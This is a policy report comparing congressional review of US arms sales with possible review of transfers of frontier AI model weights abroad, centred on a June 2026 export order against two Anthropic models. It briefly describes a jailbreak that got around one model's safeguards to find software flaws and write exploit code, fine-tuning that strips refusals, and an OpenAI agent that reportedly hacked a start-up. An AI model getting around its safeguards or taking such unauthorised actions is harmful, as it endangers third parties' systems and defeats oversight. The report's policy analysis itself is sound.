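# Legislative Review of International Transfers of Frontier AI Model Weights: Lessons from Arms Sales

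## How legislatures review arms sales, and what it means to transfer a model's weights

Should a government have to tell legislators before it lets a powerful AI model go abroad, and should they be able to stop it? The United States answered a similar question about weapons with the Arms Export Control Act (AECA) of 1976, which requires the president to notify Congress before completing a large arms sale and gives Congress a few weeks to object. A comparable law for AI would deal mainly with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without help from the company that made it.

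### How an arms sale reaches Congress

American weapons reach foreign buyers by two routes. In a government-to-government sale (officially a Foreign Military Sale), the US government sells equipment, services or training to another government. In a commercial sale (a Direct Commercial Sale), an American company sells to the foreign customer under an export licence from the State Department. Congress reviews large sales of both kinds through nearly the same steps.

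The State Department first tells the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee about a prospective sale in confidence. No statute requires this informal review. It dates from a promise the Defense Department made in a February 1976 letter, according to *Arms Sales* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. Since 2012 the State Department has used a "tiered review", which gives the committees 20 to 40 days, depending on the weapon and the destination, before the formal process begins. Members can ask questions and raise objections without publicly embarrassing the buyer. If a committee's chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) objects strongly enough to place a hold, the department generally waits, but it can go ahead regardless.

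Formal notification comes next, and this step is required by law for sales above certain dollar values. The executive notifies the Speaker of the House and the two committees, which starts a review period of 30 calendar days, or 15 for sales to NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. The period continues during a congressional recess. The president can skip the review period by declaring that an emergency requires the sale at once.

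During the review period, Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. As with any other law, both chambers must pass it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. If no resolution becomes law, the executive can conclude the sale by issuing a letter of offer and acceptance (the contract) on the government route or an export licence on the commercial route. Congress can still block the sale through ordinary legislation until the buyer takes delivery, but a signed contract may already exist by then. Breaking it could cost the US government money and damage relations with the buyer.

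Congress has never blocked a sale by joint resolution, although the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 resolutions of disapproval between 1974 and the end of 2024. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that the formal review period is too short for Congress to evaluate a complicated sale and serves mostly as a backstop. He says the substantive review happens informally, when committee staff can get classified briefings, look into who will use the weapons and negotiate changes. The executive accepts this because it avoids a public fight that might offend the buyer, and because Congress might otherwise write stricter rules. This plausibly explains why a custom with no legal force has lasted fifty years. Legislators who copied the statute for AI would leave out informal review, which seems to be the part that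 matters most.

### Why Congress wanted notice

For six years after the Foreign Military Sales Act of 1968, the president had no statutory duty to report planned arms sales to Congress. Sales grew quickly in the early 1970s, and some came as a surprise. Senator Gaylord Nelson complained that Americans learned of large 1973 sales to Persian Gulf countries only after the American press picked up a foreign news report. Mortsolf's *Revisiting the Legislative Veto Issue* recounts that Nelson and Representative Jonathan Bingham then sponsored an amendment that took effect on 30 December 1974. The Nelson-Bingham amendment, which already included the emergency exception, required notice of large government-to-government sales and gave Congress 20 days to block one by concurrent resolution. A concurrent resolution needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president, so the president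 could not veto it.

In the spring of 1976 Congress passed a stronger bill, which would also have capped worldwide US arms sales at $9 billion a year. President Ford vetoed it. He objected that Congress would be taking part in individual executive decisions, and that the Constitution does not let Congress make binding decisions without presenting them to the president. Congress made some concessions, and Ford signed the revised bill on 30 June 1976. It gave the AECA its present name, lengthened the review period from 20 days to 30 and required the executive to supply much more information about each sale. It also extended the notice requirement to commercial sales, though Congress at first had no power to block them.

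Ford's constitutional objection prevailed in 1983, when the Supreme Court decided a deportation case, *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, and struck down the kind of veto that Congress had written into the AECA. The duty to notify Congress survived, and a few weeks later Kenneth Dam, then Deputy Secretary of State, told senators that the reporting requirements and waiting periods remained in force. In 1986 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, so a president can now veto Congress's objection to a sale.

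Congress could stop an arms sale by passing a law before the 1974 Nelson-Bingham amendment, and it still can. The amendment added advance warning and a vote the president could not veto, but that vote no longer exists. Modern review consists of the warning, a pause, and some procedural rules that help senators force a vote. This still addresses Nelson's complaint, which was about learning of sales from the newspapers.

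Of the resolutions that the Congressional Research Service counted, 269 concerned government-to-government sales and only 27 concerned commercial ones. The commercial resolutions are the closer precedent for AI, because American frontier models belong to private companies, and a company sending weights abroad would be much more like a commercial arms seller than like the Pentagon.

### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

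Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful outputs. This takes a great deal of computing power and money, but the resulting weights are stored in computer files that can be copied exactly. On suitable hardware, a copy performs as well as the original, which the developer still has. Each additional fighter jet, by contrast, has to be manufactured, and the buyer must keep returning to the seller for spare parts and munitions, which gives the seller some influence for decades.

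American frontier laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how they run the models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. This arrangement lets the company monitor use, refuse requests and cut off a customer.

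Someone with a copy of the weights faces none of these restraints. They can run the model where its developer cannot see it. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing, and so remove its refusals to help with dangerous tasks. They can also copy it for somebody else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, cannot be recalled after release, and that users can bypass their safeguards. The argument applies equally to a copy handed over in private, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, whether or not the weights were published. A private recipient may have signed a contract not to fine-tune the model, but the developer would have trouble knowing whether the recipient had kept to it.

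A copy's usefulness to its holder is limited because running a frontier model for many users takes a lot of specialised chips, and because the copy does not improve when the developer trains a better model. A stolen or transferred model loses some of its value as newer ones appear. Its capacity for harm may not fall at the same rate, since a model that can find flaws in software does not get worse at finding them when a rival model improves.

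### How models and their use cross borders

From here on, a weights transfer means any event that puts a usable copy of a model's weights under the control of a person or facility in another country. A developer might install its model in a foreign data centre, perhaps to serve nearby customers faster or as part of a deal with the host government. It might also give a copy to a partner, such as an allied defence ministry, to run on the partner's own machines. Both resemble an arms sale fairly closely, in that each has a sender, a recipient and a moment of delivery.

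Publishing a model's weights openly also transfers them, to anyone with an internet connection, so there is no specific buyer for a committee to examine. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control of weights once they are published. Theft can also put a copy abroad, but it produces no application to review. Legislative review can therefore affect theft only indirectly, for instance by making officials explain how well an approved recipient guards its copy.

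With hosted access, by contrast, a customer abroad uses the model over a network while the weights stay on the provider's computers. This can still be dangerous if the model's answers are dangerous, but the provider can end access at any time, so this report does not count it as a weights transfer.

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If a model's weights were controlled, a company might therefore need a licence before a Canadian engineer could work with them at its San Francisco office, even if no copy left the country. Under the definition above, however, there would be a weights transfer only if a copy ended up under someone's control abroad.

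### Who controls these exports now

The State Department licenses the export of weapons. Most other sensitive technology falls to the Commerce Department under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. A company must apply to BIS before sending a listed item to a destination where the rules require a licence. BIS can announce in advance how it will treat a class of applications, for example by presuming denial or by deciding case by case. The rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another.

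BIS can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for named exports. The government does not publish these letters, and they often come before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Model weights have spent little time under these controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule with a new control category for certain closed model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has declined to enforce it. BIS had left hosted access uncontrolled for even longer. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that using software remotely is not an export if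 no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that industry has relied widely on those opinions. A June 2026 order on two Anthropic models departed from them, but Commerce withdrew its licence requirement after 18 days.

As of early December 2026, no US law appears to require the executive to tell Congress about a weights transfer, before or after it happens. The AECA's notification duty covers defence articles and services, along with some military items now on the Commerce list. Commerce must also notify Congress before it licenses certain large exports of semi-automatic firearms, according to the Congressional Research Service, so there is precedent for attaching such a duty to a Commerce licence. For AI, legislators mostly have to request information themselves, which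 depends on their already knowing what to ask about. In July 2026, for example, Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about the enforcement of chip export controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn Over Information* (2026).

Bills now before Congress address related issues, but not international transfers of model weights. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip-export measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, has a notice procedure for chips modelled on the AECA's. Senate negotiators have separately drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington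 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Congress has the authority to go further, because the Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce. Khawam points out that the executive's export powers under both ECRA and the AECA are delegations of that power. The harder problem is that a transfer of weights may not involve a government decision that Congress could delay. Arms sales already needed one in 1974, so Congress could simply insert a pause before the decision took effect. With the 2025 rule unenforced and the June order withdrawn, a company sending weights to a friendly country may need no licence, in which case perhaps no official knows about the transfer. A law that required notice "before issuing a licence" could therefore produce no notices unless companies were first required to apply for licences.

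## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to get an export licence before letting any foreigner use either of two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 could reportedly find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and Fable 5 was a version that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity work. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. Congress had no formal role in either decision.

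### A voluntary scheme for new models

On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave security agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for checking new models. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

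Under one clause of Trump's order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers. The new scheme was therefore optional, but Commerce kept whatever authority it had under ECRA. The action against Anthropic technically did not breach the order, although a developer who had read only the first clause might not have expected it. The agencies had until the start of August to set their threshold, so in mid-June Commerce probably had no agreed definition of a dangerous model to apply.

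### From shutdown to withdrawal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the two models to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the controls were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

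The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities in real time and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of those customers. That night the company switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

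Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. How dangerous the jailbreak was remains in dispute. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Spencer Fane's lawyers agree that less capable models could reproduce the results, but add that Amazon's researchers also produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaws. The administration complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Commerce does not seem to have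 published its own assessment, so it is hard for outsiders to tell who was right.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards but remained unavailable, presumably because Anthropic sold it to the general public and Commerce could not vet all of its users. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

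Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick gave a vaguer public explanation on X, saying that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

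Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the exact terms of those commitments are secret. They add that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic announced, among other things, that it would give the government access to frontier models before release. The executive order had made such access voluntary four weeks earlier, but Anthropic agreed to it while two of its products were under a government ban.

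### The two legal grounds, and a lawsuit that ended early

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One was a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick never identified the items for which Mythos 5 or Fable 5 was necessary. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

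Four members of Congress raised a procedural objection to the same provision, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, on their reading, section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Commerce might answer that interim controls are meant for cases with no time for that process. This argument is reasonable, but accepting it would let Commerce avoid the process whenever it called a control interim.

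The other provision was a Commerce regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b). It allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The lawyers at Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce some factual basis for finding such a risk, but they object that Commerce used a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

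This seems the most serious objection, since a risk from Russian intelligence does not obviously justify requiring a license for a Canadian programmer. The government's best reply is probably that a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian programmer online. That might justify strict identity checks, but the government gave Anthropic only 90 minutes' warning, and Anthropic could perhaps have built such checks with more time.

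Critics also disputed whether using a model over a network is an export, which bears on what a new law should cover. That objection would not help a company that wanted to send the weights abroad. The *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving a foreigner access to model weights probably releases technology. Commerce would therefore have a stronger legal case if it used an is-informed letter to stop a weights transfer, though it would still have to answer the objections about scope and process.

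A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington to have the order vacated. Legion is American, but it employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, and its product depended on Anthropic's models. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

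The controls ended a week after Legion sued. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore did not rule on either legal ground, and Commerce can rely on both again. Courts may rarely get to rule on orders that end this quickly, which strengthens the argument for giving Congress some way to examine them.

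### What Congress knew and when

Congress could learn of the order from Anthropic's public statement on the evening of 12 June, and could read its wording once Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), shows how little information they had. They based their understanding on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts", and they first asked Commerce to confirm which regulation it had used.

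The members asked twelve questions, among them what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, who had done the technical evaluations, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained on sale. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what would persuade Commerce to lift the controls, who would make that decision, and whether other developers had received similar letters. The members requested answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified discussion. It is unclear whether Commerce replied.

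In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which also reviews arms sales. He said there had been no interagency review of the order and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter. The order cutting off all Canadian customers therefore went to fewer departments than an application to serve one of them normally would have.

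Kessler's answer was about is-informed letters in general. As reported, it did not address the members' question about section 4817, which concerns a separate process. He declined to say whether Jassy had complained to the White House, but insisted the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI's role in assessing models.

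The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, wondered whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. BIS was asking to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, which gave Kessler a good reason to cooperate. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution, implying that the June order would encourage them to volunteer.

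Members had learned something about the process by then, but the models had been back for more than a week.

### The case for acting quickly, and for a statutory process

The administration never fully defended in public how it acted, though it cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies would misuse advanced models. The case for speed is easy to reconstruct. If a jailbreak unlocks a model's hacking ability, a hostile agency can use it as soon as it learns of it, and fixing the model later would not erase the agency's knowledge of any vulnerabilities it had already found. Advance warning of the controls would have given such an agency time to rush to use the model before they took effect. A detailed public explanation might also have taught the technique to others.

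This is a good argument against consulting the public, but a weaker one against informing a few legislators in confidence. Arms-sales committees already receive sensitive information privately, and the four House members had offered to meet in a classified setting. The need to act quickly also explains only the first few days without a briefing. By 18 June both models had been off for almost a week, so a briefing would not have delayed anything.

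Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. In its statement on 12 June, it called for a way to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument earlier that month in an essay, quoted by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, which proposed third-party assessments and "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic also had a commercial interest in such a process, since evidence and hearings would give it more time to keep selling a disputed model.

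The worry about favouritism was still fair. Anthropic was already suing the government because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. If other companies' models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, as Anthropic maintained, Commerce had to explain why it had restricted only one company. It may have had a good reason, and a requirement to give that reason and the test results to a committee would have helped the administration if it was acting in good faith and embarrassed it if it was retaliating against Anthropic.

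The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) thought the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework for AI. In July, after an OpenAI agent had hacked a technology start-up, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had signed the letter questioning Lutnick's order only a month before, but the two positions are consistent, since a legislator can want the government to be able to shut a model down and also want it to explain its reasons when it does.

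### Notice when the government imposes or lifts controls

A law copied from the AECA would not have covered the 12 June order, because it would require notice only when the executive wanted to allow a transfer. Nelson and Bingham were worried about too many weapons leaving the country, so it made sense for them to require notice of sales and not of refusals.

The two later letters did permit exports, so they look more like the decisions that Congress reviews under the AECA. But a law requiring notice "before issuing a licence" would not have covered them either, because Lutnick did not issue any licences. He removed the need for one, first for a list of organisations and then for everybody. A law meant to inform Congress of permissions therefore has to cover exemptions and the withdrawal of controls as well. Section 38(f) of the AECA provides a precedent by requiring the president to give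 Congress 30 days' notice before removing an item from the Munitions List, the official list of controlled weapons.

Congress should perhaps hear about restrictions as well, since the effects of the June order seem to deserve legislators' attention at least as much as a routine sale of missiles to Norway. The order cut off an allied government's testing institute, led some European lawmakers to describe American control over access as a "kill switch", and gave Commerce the leverage to obtain commitments from a private company.

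Congress cannot always rely on news coverage to learn of export restrictions, and those most relevant to weights transfers are the least likely to be reported. The June order became public within hours because Anthropic had to explain to hundreds of millions of people why its models had disappeared. If Commerce had instead sent a letter forbidding the company to install one copy of Mythos 5 at an allied defence ministry, nobody outside the two governments and Anthropic would have noticed any change, and the company might have kept quiet to stay on good terms with Commerce.

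A waiting period would be unsuitable for restrictions because it would leave a dangerous model available during congressional review. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act offers a better pattern. It requires the president to consult Congress beforehand where possible and, immediately after using the statute's powers, to report what was done and why. A weights law could require a similar report within a few days of any order restricting a frontier model, with the sensitive parts classified. The twelve questions from June would make a decent first draft of the report's contents. Commerce uses is-informed letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, so the duty would have to be limited to AI models to avoid overwhelming the committees with reports.

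Legislative review is more awkward when controls are being lifted. If Congress had been entitled to 30 days' notice before the 30 June withdrawal took effect, Fable 5 would have stayed unavailable until the end of July, even if the original order had been a mistake. But a company may have made undisclosed promises to get the controls lifted, and legislators have good reason to want to see them.

The answer probably depends on what the company may do once the controls are gone. Anthropic switched off hosted access within hours in June and could do so again, so a prompt report to Congress with the company's commitments attached would be enough for hosted access. But no one can reliably recall a copy of the weights from abroad. Lutnick's withdrawal covered the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of both models, according to the wording published by Cybersecurity News, and it appears to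 make no exception for weights. A law could restore customers' access at once while keeping the licence requirement and the pause for Congress for any transfer of the weights.

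## Deciding which transfers the law covers

The AECA's requirement to notify Congress works because an arms sale cannot go ahead until the executive issues a letter of offer or an export licence. A company sending a model's weights abroad may need neither, in which case the executive has no approval to withhold or to notify Congress about.

Congress could fix this by requiring a licence for certain weights transfers, so that it would have a Commerce decision to review. Alternatively, it could require the company to file a notice some days before the transfer, whether or not Commerce requires a licence. Export rules already contain something similar for chips. Companies can ship some AI chips to China under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, but they must apply to BIS at least 25 days beforehand, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025),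 part of an online archive of AI laws. A filing duty in statute would be harder for an administration to switch off, because the notices would continue even if Commerce stopped requiring licences. The short history of controls on model weights suggests that losing the licence requirement is a real risk.

### The 2025 control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the closest the United States has come to creating the necessary event. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. A company would need a licence to export those weights to any country, re-export them to another, or transfer them within a foreign country.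 BIS wanted a worldwide requirement because it saw some risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient was trustworthy and the destination was an ally.

The classification applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). It excluded published weights. It also excluded any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's analysis, explains that developers could make this comparison themselves or ask BIS to classify the model.

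BIS would probably have issued few licences, even though the rule's licence requirement applied worldwide. Under an exception, companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 partner countries could receive controlled weights without a licence if they kept them in a secure facility outside the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. If the recipient had its headquarters anywhere else, BIS would presume denial. Most transfers would therefore have needed no licence or had little chance of getting one. Under a law requiring notice before each licence, the government would have had to notify Congress only of the few transfers BIS was willing to license, such as a copy for a Gulf state's AI company that BIS had decided to favour. Those might be the transfers that most deserve attention, but the government would not have had to notify Congress when a British or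 Japanese company received a copy of the most capable model in the world.

The list of partners also differed from the one Congress uses for weapons. Poland and Israel both qualify for the shorter 15-day review of arms sales, but neither was among the 18 partners. Legislators who want lighter treatment for allies would have to decide which ones they trust to keep model weights secure, separately from which ones they would arm.

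On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the weights control, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026), whose author did not know why. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that BIS had still not formally rescinded the original rule. A company that exports controlled weights without a licence therefore still seems to be breaking the rule, although nobody enforces it.

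Commerce should have formally notified Congress of that decision. Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. That statute requires agencies to submit new rules to both chambers before they take effect, and gives Congress 60 days to disapprove them under special procedures. Commerce argued that its press release was only the first step towards a new rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted this about the planned rescission, but concluded that Commerce should have submitted the order to stop enforcing because it was already final.

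GAO gave this answer on 12 May 2026, a year after the policy began, and GAO cannot make Commerce comply. Commerce was therefore already required to give notice of the most important decision yet on exporting model weights, and it did not. This is another argument for putting the duty on the company. If a transfer is unlawful until the company files a notice, its lawyers have a strong reason to file one, even when the administration would rather Congress did not ask about the transfer.

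### A copy for a foreign buyer

The easiest transfer to cover is one in which a developer gives a copy of the weights to a foreign government, company or laboratory. It has an identifiable sender, recipient and date, and the recipient can then do everything that possession of the weights allows. There would probably be few such transfers, at least at first, so the committees could study each one. There seems to be no good reason to leave them out of the law.

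A foreign company could have its subsidiary in Ohio collect the copy, in which case nothing would cross a border at the time. A new law could cover such transfers by looking at where the recipient's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as the Diffusion Rule's exception did for a similar problem. The law should also cover modified copies. The rule's provision on foreign-made weights expressly included fine-tuned versions and quantised ones, whose numbers are stored less precisely to save memory. Without such wording, a developer could alter a model slightly and claim to have sent a different one.

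Updates are more awkward to cover. A defence ministry that receives a model in January will probably want its successor by summer, and a full review of every version would waste time. But if one notice covered all future versions, legislators might approve a fairly ordinary model and find two years later that they had also approved a very dangerous one. A reasonable compromise would let a notice cover minor updates but require a new notice when the developer sends a substantially more capable model.

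The Diffusion Rule also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. A company that trained a large enough model abroad on controlled American chips would need a US licence to send the weights to another country. This would stop developers from escaping the rule by training abroad. But if the law did the same, Congress would be reviewing transfers between two foreign companies that may have no staff in America, and it would be hard to find out whether they had complied. A first law could reasonably cover foreign subsidiaries of American developers and leave other foreign companies to Commerce.

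### The developer's own data centres abroad

When an American developer installs its model in a data centre in another country, the law should count this as a weights transfer, even if the developer gives the model to nobody else, employs the staff and controls the passwords. The local government could still seize the machines, and local spies could recruit the technicians.

Transfers of this kind are also part of running an AI service. BIS accepted in the Diffusion Rule that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A company may put copies on many servers and add more when demand rises. If each copy had to wait 30 days for Congress, the service would suffer, and the committees would learn very little new from the later notices.

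Legislators would learn more from a notice about the data centre than from one about each copy of the weights it holds. They would want to know who owns the data centre, who guards it and what the host government could demand under local law, and the answers are the same for every copy inside. The Diffusion Rule's conditions for approved data centres show how specific the requirements can be. Operators had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used, have an outside assessor certify their security every year, and build server rooms without windows. Those with the broadest form of approval also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a data centre in a new location.

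A weights law could borrow that last idea by requiring a notice before a frontier model first goes to a new foreign site, after which the developer could move copies in and out freely. But a site secure enough for this year's model may not be secure enough for next year's. Regular reports on which models each site holds would at least let legislators notice this problem. The 2025 rule already required approved operators to report their chips to BIS twice a year, so a similar list of models would not be a great burden.

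### Hosted access

Commerce's June order treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's models over a network as an export, and a new law could do the same. There is a decent argument for this. As an essay in Just Security points out, a foreign adversary does not always need the weights, because the model's answers may contain technical information that export law controls. Working attack code, for example, may be just as useful to an adversary wherever the computer that wrote it is located.

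Until June, BIS had consistently taken the other view in its 2009, 2011 and 2014 advisory opinions on the remote use of software. The Diffusion Rule likewise imposed no new limits on access through apps and APIs. According to Mayer Brown, BIS still had the three opinions on its website at the end of June 2026. The opinions are only the bureau's reading of its rules, so it could presumably abandon them without congressional approval.

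The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then pending in Congress, would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill's existence as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. It is some evidence of that but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt, and courts are wary of reading much into bills that have not passed. The Act would settle the question in BIS's favour. It would not by itself require anyone to get a licence, because BIS would still have to write rules specifying which items and customers needed one. Those rules could cover a Chinese company renting controlled American chips as well as one using an American chatbot.

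The Act could make a badly worded weights law produce too many notices. If Congress required notice of every licence involving a frontier model, and BIS then began to license remote access, the committees would receive notices about foreign software firms opening API accounts, perhaps thousands of them, and could easily miss the one about a copy of the weights. It would be better to require notice only when a copy of the weights is transferred. Congress has less need to examine hosted access in advance, because a provider can close an account after discovering a mistake.

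The law would also have to distinguish hosted access from a transfer. A developer might describe its model as hosted even though a foreign government owned the data centre and employed the people who ran it. Customers can also sometimes extract information about a model through its interface. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions required operators to limit how fast data could leave, with stricter limits on any interface that would let someone extract the weights within six months. A law could treat access as a transfer if the customer can download the weights or controls the machines that store them, regardless of how the contract describes the arrangement.

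### Foreign employees

A law could also use the deemed-export principle to cover foreign engineers who handle weights inside the United States. The security worry is reasonable because an employee with the right permissions could copy the weights, and a foreign government might pressure the employee's relatives at home.

Foreign employees' access to model weights is a poor subject for legislative review. American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and a congressional committee is poorly suited to decide whether each of them may start work. The Diffusion Rule largely avoided the problem by exempting permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, regardless of nationality. Its security conditions instead required approved data centres to vet their staff and run a programme to detect insider threats, which also addresses the risk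 that an American employee takes a bribe.

The test used for customers would also work for a developer's own staff abroad. An engineer in London who works on weights stored in Oregon, through a connection that does not allow downloading, has not received a copy. If the London office keeps its own copy, the office is a foreign site and the developer should give notice of it. A law that instead treated every foreign colleague as a recipient would cover a good deal of Google's daily work, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

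### Publishing the weights

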